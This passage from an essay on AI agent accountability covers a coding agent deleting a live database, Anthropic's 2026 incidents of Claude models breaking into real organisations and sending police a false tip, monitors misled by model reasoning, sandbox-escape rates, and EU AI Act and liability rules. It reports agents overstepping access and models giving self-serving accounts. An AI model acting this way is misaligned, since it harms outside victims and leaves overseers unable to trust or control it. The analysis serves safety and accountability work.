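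The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS had a separate staging environment, which Replit's users had lacked, but the token worked outside it. The separation therefore protected the live data only while the agent kept to the access its task required.

Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, explains that someone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same command directly to Railway's servers, the deletion was immediate and irreversible. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

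Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The practical result for PocketOS was the same either way, because customers are unlikely to use a restriction they don't know about.

### When limits fall short

The $1,000 bound depends on adding up the harm from separate refunds, but other actions do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Deleting old backups does little damage if the live database is intact, as does resetting the live database if the backups still exist. An agent with permission to do both can destroy all the data, although a reviewer who looked at each permission separately might approve both.

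For this reason, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that people should review the combinations of actions an agent can take. It also points out that an agent may have hidden influence. An agent that cannot read salary records might still be able to approve someone else's request to read them, or trigger another agent that can. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a reviewer can rarely check them all.

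The harm of a single action can also depend on circumstances. A fuller version of the bound is

harm of one action ≤ max *L*(*a*, *s*), taken over every action *a* in *A* and every situation *s* that might arise

Novel conditions are a problem here too, because somebody has to think of them beforehand. Deleting a test database is harmless if it contains only test data. On Replit in July 2025 it also contained the live data, so the same command deleted that too. The refund cap has a similar weakness. If the shop sells medicine and each refund automatically cancels the order, a $50 refund might leave a patient without treatment, and a cap on the money lost doesn't limit that injury.

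An action that was safe when it was authorised may not stay safe. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a system can permit an action even though the evidence supporting it is out of date. For example, an agent with permission to delete the files of closed accounts might work from an old list and delete the files of a customer who has since reopened their account.

Tight limits also make an agent less useful. If four of the shop's 20 daily refund claims are for between $50 and $200, those customers have to wait for an employee. Raising the limit to $200 per refund would let the agent handle them, but the worst case would rise to 20 × $200 = $4,000 a day. The shop could also keep a daily limit of $1,000, but five $200 refunds would use it up.

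For coding agents, whose tasks vary much more, the drawback is harder to avoid. Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who find limits annoying may remove them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, start with permission checks switched off. A limit also fails if somebody configures it wrongly, as in one of the Anthropic incidents in the next section.

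### Approval by habit

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. This weakens a safeguard that otherwise seems to avoid the choice between safety and usefulness, since the agent can take any risky action a person approves. Anthropic reported in an earlier article that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

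Anthropic also reports an experiment that gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

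The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing manual approval with its automated check, a language model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it would have allowed, the testers rejected only six, so 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten, would have passed both.

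An automated check makes a harmful action less likely, but it can fail in ways nobody predicted and, unlike a cap, doesn't limit the harm when it fails. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 from real work at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

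People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some users may reject a plan because they dislike it, so these rates do not measure how well people notice danger. But the figures support asking for approval at a few important points, as Replit does when a user publishes a change that could delete live data.

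### Setting permissions for agents

The standard principle for deciding what an agent may do is least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the permissions that its job requires. Computer scientists have recommended it since the 1970s. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to agents and advises developers to:

- give an agent permissions for its current task, and not permanently;
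- check whether it may use a tool before it does so;
- limit the rate of its actions, which also helps to reveal attempts to gain wider access.

Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. An agent that needs more access should get explicit authorisation for it.

A developer can keep an agent's access to a minimum in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists limits a developer can set, including which tools the agent can see, the recipient or amount of each action, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. It recommends judging a permission system by how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much trouble it causes users, as well as by how many attacks it stops. The first two measures matter because users will switch off a system that is too annoying.

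*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that few organisations achieve least privilege in practice. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies have usually assigned permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. The paper argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent becomes.

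This is a strong argument for issuing fewer credentials, but it depends on the agent being unable to find others. The PocketOS agent used a token that someone had created for a different purpose and left in a file. Software that chooses permissions can also get them wrong. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models tried to infer which permissions a task needed, but omitted some necessary ones and included others that were unused or sensitive.

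### Who set the limits, and who bore the loss

The Singapore guidance makes whoever controls the product responsible for isolating the agent. This is easy to apply to Replit, which the AI Incident Database lists as both developer and deployer. Replit had built the agent, hosted Lemkin's app and given the app a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin could write instructions but had no way to enforce a freeze. He bore the immediate loss, which turned out to be mainly time and worry because the data was recoverable.

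Lemkin could have asked how the databases worked before he trusted the agent with real records. But Replit offered the product to people who might not know what to ask. Replit only had to consider that an agent able to delete live data might do so. It did not need to foresee the empty queries or the agent's response to them. Its quick repairs also suggest that separating the databases was feasible.

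The PocketOS case is an example of the problem of many hands. Railway allowed immediate deletion and issued a token with excessive access. PocketOS stored that token where the agent could find it. Cursor supplied the agent and the rules that failed to restrain it. Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and says PocketOS would never have kept the token if it had known what the token could do. Tom's Hardware thought Railway's post appeared to admit some fault.

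The car-rental companies had set none of these limits, but on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect vehicles and the companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the missing data.

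Similar accidents have continued. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported the loss of a year of lecture notes. A company that lets an agent delete valuable data without restriction can now hardly argue that a deletion was unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted the trigger.

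## A false police tip and a search through old records: Anthropic in 2026

Some AI failures can stay hidden for months, whereas somebody usually notices within hours when a coding agent deletes a live database. In 2026 Anthropic searched old records of its own tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations. It also learned that one model had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Logs of these actions existed all along, but they were of no use until someone read them, and Anthropic misinterpreted them at first.

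### How the incidents came to light

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company called Irregular. These were "capture the flag" exercises, which Anthropic uses to measure how well a model can hack. The model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had a live connection. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking, since these would have interfered with the measurement.

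Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what three models did. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional one in its evaluation and took data from it in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

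| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's systems. Anthropic did not notice. |
| April | The earliest of the break-ins in the July report took place. |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. |
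| 23 July | Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. |
| 24 July | It identified three incidents. |
| 27 July | It notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. |
| 30 July | It published its first report. |
| August | It found the January incident. |
| 31 August | It described new monitoring and rules for its testing partners. |
| 9 September | It published a longer investigation and withdrew its first explanation. |
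| 7 October | It told Philadelphia police about the tip. |
| 9 October | It published a report on the tip and similar cases. |

### What the records made possible

Each test run leaves a transcript, a log of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins. Anthropic could also identify the victims from the transcripts. This mattered because the two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything, and so could not have asked for an explanation.

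The search took about a day. Some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's files since April, but Anthropic didn't look for it until a competitor admitted to a similar problem.

The quick search was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This fits Bovens's remark that the prospect of hard questions changes behaviour in advance, since preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before the reviewers had read anything.

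Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The designers of the actual search also knew what these incidents looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of harm would be harder to find.

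### Records that nobody read in time

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. A sample can easily miss rare failures. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad runs is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

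The false police tip came from a different kind of test, in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 visit randomly selected web pages, invent example tasks and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page concerned an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

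The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. Anthropic could hardly have predicted a false murder tip, but anyone who sends a model to random web pages to invent tasks can expect it to find forms whose submissions are read by real people. A block on all form submissions, enforced outside the model, would have prevented the tip even if no one had foreseen it.

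The tip did little damage because it ended up in spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic could not have counted on that safeguard, which belonged to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was actually 81 days. Better monitoring can help a company notice such an incident sooner, but how quickly it then tells the people affected depends on its own decisions. After the July break-ins, Anthropic began contacting the victims within three days of identifying them.

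Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data or got around limits on one of its own tools. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

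Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The department therefore did part of what a forum does, by hearing from the company and judging its conduct. The clearest consequence was one Anthropic imposed on itself. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

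### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It reasoned that Claude had been misinformed about the internet and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The transcripts seemed to support this. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and kept to that view.

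By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

One experiment gave especially strong evidence against the first explanation. Researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but explained them away or ignored them while pursuing the task.

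Its answers to questions also depended on who would supposedly read them. When researchers paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see.

Anthropic now blames what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even if this could cause harm. It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 in any sense "knew" that the internet was real. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive. The false instruction about internet access probably contributed too, so the July account was more incomplete than wrong.

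The whole log was an accurate record of what the model did and wrote, but the model's written reasoning was poor evidence of why it acted. The Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked" was no better as evidence of why that agent acted.

A model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor in the same way. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the recorded incidents, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not work in every case. The monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused, since its actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise.

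Anthropic has more to answer for under the new explanation. An operational failure raises the question of who should have checked the internet connection, but biased reasoning and recklessness also raise questions about how the company trained and tested its models. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both tendencies before and did not claim they were new. It had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and could not be solved within its proper limits.

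Few people would have predicted the route Mythos 5 took, but it was obvious that a model told to hack might reach the internet, so the exercises were supposed to be isolated from it. A bounded action space would have worked here even with a reckless model, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Anthropic now requires its partners to verify the isolation before every test.

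### Running an incident again

Investigators can restart a recorded AI run from any point, which they can't do with a car crash. They load the transcript up to that point and let the model continue, repeating this many times to see how often it does something harmful. They can also change one detail and compare the results.

Anthropic did this with the attack by Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

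| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. None of the original instructions specified which systems the model could attack. Adding this would have taken almost no effort, so leaving it out is hard to defend under the Hand formula.

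However, a single sentence at the start of Mythos 5's original run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, might not have been enough. When researchers reminded the model of its limits immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Re-enactment can also show that a good outcome was partly luck. In July Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped. When researchers restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs.

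How often the model would stop during a longer run depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

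### Rates for other models

Restarting a transcript tests a model in a situation that another run has already created. To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and had another AI system run them. In the first simulation, the model was given a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside its limits. Researchers counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. In the second, models were given coding and other technical tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of their isolated environment.

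| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports the hacking results from 150 runs. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error is roughly 5 to 8 percentage points either way. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were too close to tell apart. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to leave its environment, although Sonnet 4.6 is higher in the company's own figures.

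These rates help compare models in one artificial situation, but they are not the probability that the original incident would happen. The AI system running the exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the figures. The setting was also fake, so a model that called it a simulation was right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only in runs where they had stated that their surroundings were not real, and nobody can be sure they would behave the same way on the real internet.

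A hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, offers a rough comparison with real conditions. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two tests used different tasks and definitions of harm, so the gap between 21% and 82% does not measure an error in either, but it does show how much a rate can change with the situation.

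The same model can look very safe in one recorded incident and very unsafe in another. Opus 5 held back every time when it was restarted from Mythos 5's transcript, just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package. It almost always went ahead when restarted from the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. Opus 4.7 scored only 22% in the simulated exercise, yet it had caused the harm that Anthropic considered the most serious in the three incidents the company reported in July.

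Re-enactment is most useful to accountability as a way to test precautions, because it can show whether a clearer instruction or a different model would probably have changed the outcome. It also affects which failures count as foreseeable later. Anthropic has added these scenarios to its pre-release tests, so if a future model fails them and the company releases it anyway, the company will have known about the risk.

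### What to record

The reviews depended on several kinds of information, and the search would have been easier if Anthropic had recorded one more.

| What a log should contain | Why it mattered in these cases |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions | They showed that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access and had not limited where it could search. |
| Every action and result, with internet addresses | They identified the organisations that the models had attacked. |
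| The model's written reasoning, kept separable from its actions | Investigators needed both, and had to test what a monitor would notice without the reasoning. |
| Whether the run could reach the internet, measured by something other than the model | A reliable record of this would have identified the runs that the first search missed. |
| The exact version of the model | Nobody can restart a run faithfully with a different version. |

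### Who should read it, and how soon

How quickly someone must read the log depends on how much time passes between the first warning sign and the harm. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful package at about its 1,400th. Runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, a person watching for internet access would have had at least seven hours to intervene. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. The police tip required only one form, so even an instant alert afterwards would have come too late, and only a check before the form was submitted could have stopped it.

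At one minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of the large search would take one person about 77 working years to read. So AI monitors have to do most of the reading, and people have to investigate what the monitors flag.

Anthropic describes a new system that monitors its high-risk tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In later trials on the recorded incidents, the blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them after it knew what had happened, so the trials are weaker evidence about kinds of failure it has not yet seen.

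The people who receive the alerts also need the time and authority to act on them. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training exercises earlier in the year, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Privacy and storage

Detailed logs can expose the private data of the people they are supposed to protect. Opus 4.7 downloaded email addresses and chat histories belonging to a real company's users, so the transcript of that attack may contain a second copy of that data. Deleting the copy would protect the users but destroy evidence. A company could keep the actions and addresses in one place and the sensitive contents in another that only a few named investigators can open. The problem is greater in ordinary use, where a log of everything an agent does may include a customer's medical questions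 or business plans.

Short retention periods reduce this risk, but incidents can go undiscovered for a long time. Anthropic found the January break-in in August. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the transcript of the break-in would probably have been gone. European law also imposes duties to keep logs, as the next section explains.

Storing transcripts is fairly cheap, but reviewing them costs much more. If each of the 481 million transcripts took up 200 kilobytes, they would fill about 96 terabytes and cost about $1,900 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. If an AI review cost five cents per transcript, reviewing them all would cost $24 million. Reviewing only the 9.2 million that a simple scan picked out would cost $460,000, but would miss any relevant transcripts the scan left out.

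### Whether outsiders could check

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the company's account with the model's recorded actions. In July it withheld the transcripts of the other incidents to protect the organisations affected. Its October report did not name the websites involved and gave less detail than usual, again to protect the organisations affected and also to avoid exposing security weaknesses. These are good reasons, but without the withheld material outsiders cannot check whether the search was complete or whether the excerpts are representative.

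AISI ran the tests itself, so it could give an independent account of them. It published that account on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment of the same incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If Anthropic alone had been able to examine the runs, the public might have heard only one explanation.

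METR's investigation was to be the main outside check on the four break-ins. Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would have wide access to transcripts and could talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers could use internal systems much as employees do, which raised questions about their independence. Closer access lets investigators see more but also makes them depend on the company's cooperation.

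METR's other work shows how much the terms of a review can vary. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the Hugging Face break-in and was published on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A later paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

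As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on Anthropic's four break-ins. Until it does, outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic's own account, apart from one published transcript.

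## European law: records, tests and liability without fault

Outsiders who want to check Anthropic's account of its break-ins depend largely on what the company agrees to show them. In the European Union, two laws give regulators and injured people a right to some records. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets out what makers of certain systems must test, record and report. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers who pays when a defective product, including software, injures someone.

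### Testing for what a maker can foresee

The AI Act's duties on testing and logging apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Others are safety-related parts of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. These duties do not apply to most of the systems in the earlier cases. Chatbots and coding agents are not usually high-risk, cars have their own approval rules, and the Act does not cover military weapons.

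The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks the duties address.

Article 9 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to manage risks throughout the system's life. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any other risks found through monitoring after sale. The Act allows some risk to remain, provided it is acceptable.

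The provider must test the system before release, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand (European Commission's *Article 9*). Fixing the thresholds in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. But the provider chooses them, and as the GPT-4o update showed, a system can get good results despite a fault that none of the tests measure.

The robustness rules in Article 15, as given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, require a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. Back-up systems and fail-safe plans can help. If a system goes on learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. These rules do not guarantee good performance in novel conditions, so a fail-safe that works whatever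 the model does may be the most useful measure the article mentions.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems (Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*). Suppose a company sells software that reads adults' X-rays. A hurried doctor might well use it on a child's X-ray, so the company has to consider that risk. It probably does not have to consider the risk that a vet will use it on an animal's X-ray.

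The definition also leaves out surprising behaviour by the system during proper use. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the software misreads an adult's X-ray from it, nobody has misused anything. The company had to address this risk beforehand only if it was known or reasonably foreseeable. Once monitoring reveals the fault, the risk is known and the company has to deal with it. If the fault was unforeseeable, Article 9 may therefore protect later patients but not the first one.

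The law firm White & Case, in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), lists reasonably foreseeable misuse among the core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, explains that providers have to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. A regulator can therefore compare a provider's measures with the best current practice, although that practice keeps changing.

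A company that adapts someone else's system may not know the system's weaknesses. Under the 2026 amendments, if another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. This should make it harder for knowledge to get lost when a system passes between companies. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

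### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must cover events that help people identify dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

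Other providers have to work out which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging the system's individual outputs, which can help a provider find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and notice gradual changes.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (deployers are the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The six-month minimum would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in. Providers must keep the technical documentation, including test reports, for ten years after the system goes on sale.

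Providers must also use these records. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Deployers must monitor the systems too, and if they have reason to think a system is dangerous, they must tell the provider and stop using it.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They must report as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident (European Commission's *Article 73*). The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

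According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance describes these incident reports as an early warning for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. But the deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't start if nobody notices it.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

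| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Risk management, testing, logging and robustness for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 |

The amendments postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can enforce those duties yet.

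The law also has a large exemption for older designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from reworking products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to sell a system just before the deadline and then leave it unchanged.

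Medical devices remain under the Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify where the Act's requirements can be limited because existing product laws already give equal protection. Machinery has moved to separate rules, which must include similar safeguards by August 2028.

### Liability without fault

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and regulators can fine companies that break it, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, is meant to provide that right. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The older rules still cover earlier products.

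The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs in the cloud. AI developers therefore count as manufacturers, as do companies that sell someone else's system under their own brand. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

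This resolves much of Matthias's puzzle about learning machines, at least on compensation. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. The directive's introductory recitals add that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not have the force of its articles.

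Matthias's lift manufacturer could have argued that its system had changed since delivery. Under the directive, manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, for example because they can send updates. If continued learning substantially modifies a product, it counts as a new product and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

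Under the directive, someone else's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The Florida jury made Tesla pay a third of the compensation for the Key Largo crash, whereas under EU law the maker of a defective car would owe an injured bystander the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

The new rules take effect only through national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for all member states to adopt them, and it is unclear how many will meet it. Late adoption would matter to victims because they generally cannot use a directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

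### Evidence and presumptions

The family of Naibel Benavides Leon needed an expert to recover data that Tesla said it did not have. Under the directive, a claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

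If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the claimant shows that the product:

- broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which includes lacking the logging equipment that the law requires;
- obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If the technology is so complicated that proving the defect or its link to the damage would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes the defect or link once the claimant shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works inside or prove that the task is too difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

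Under these rules, if a court cannot find out why a system acted as it did, that uncertainty no longer automatically favours the company that built it.

### When nobody could have discovered the defect

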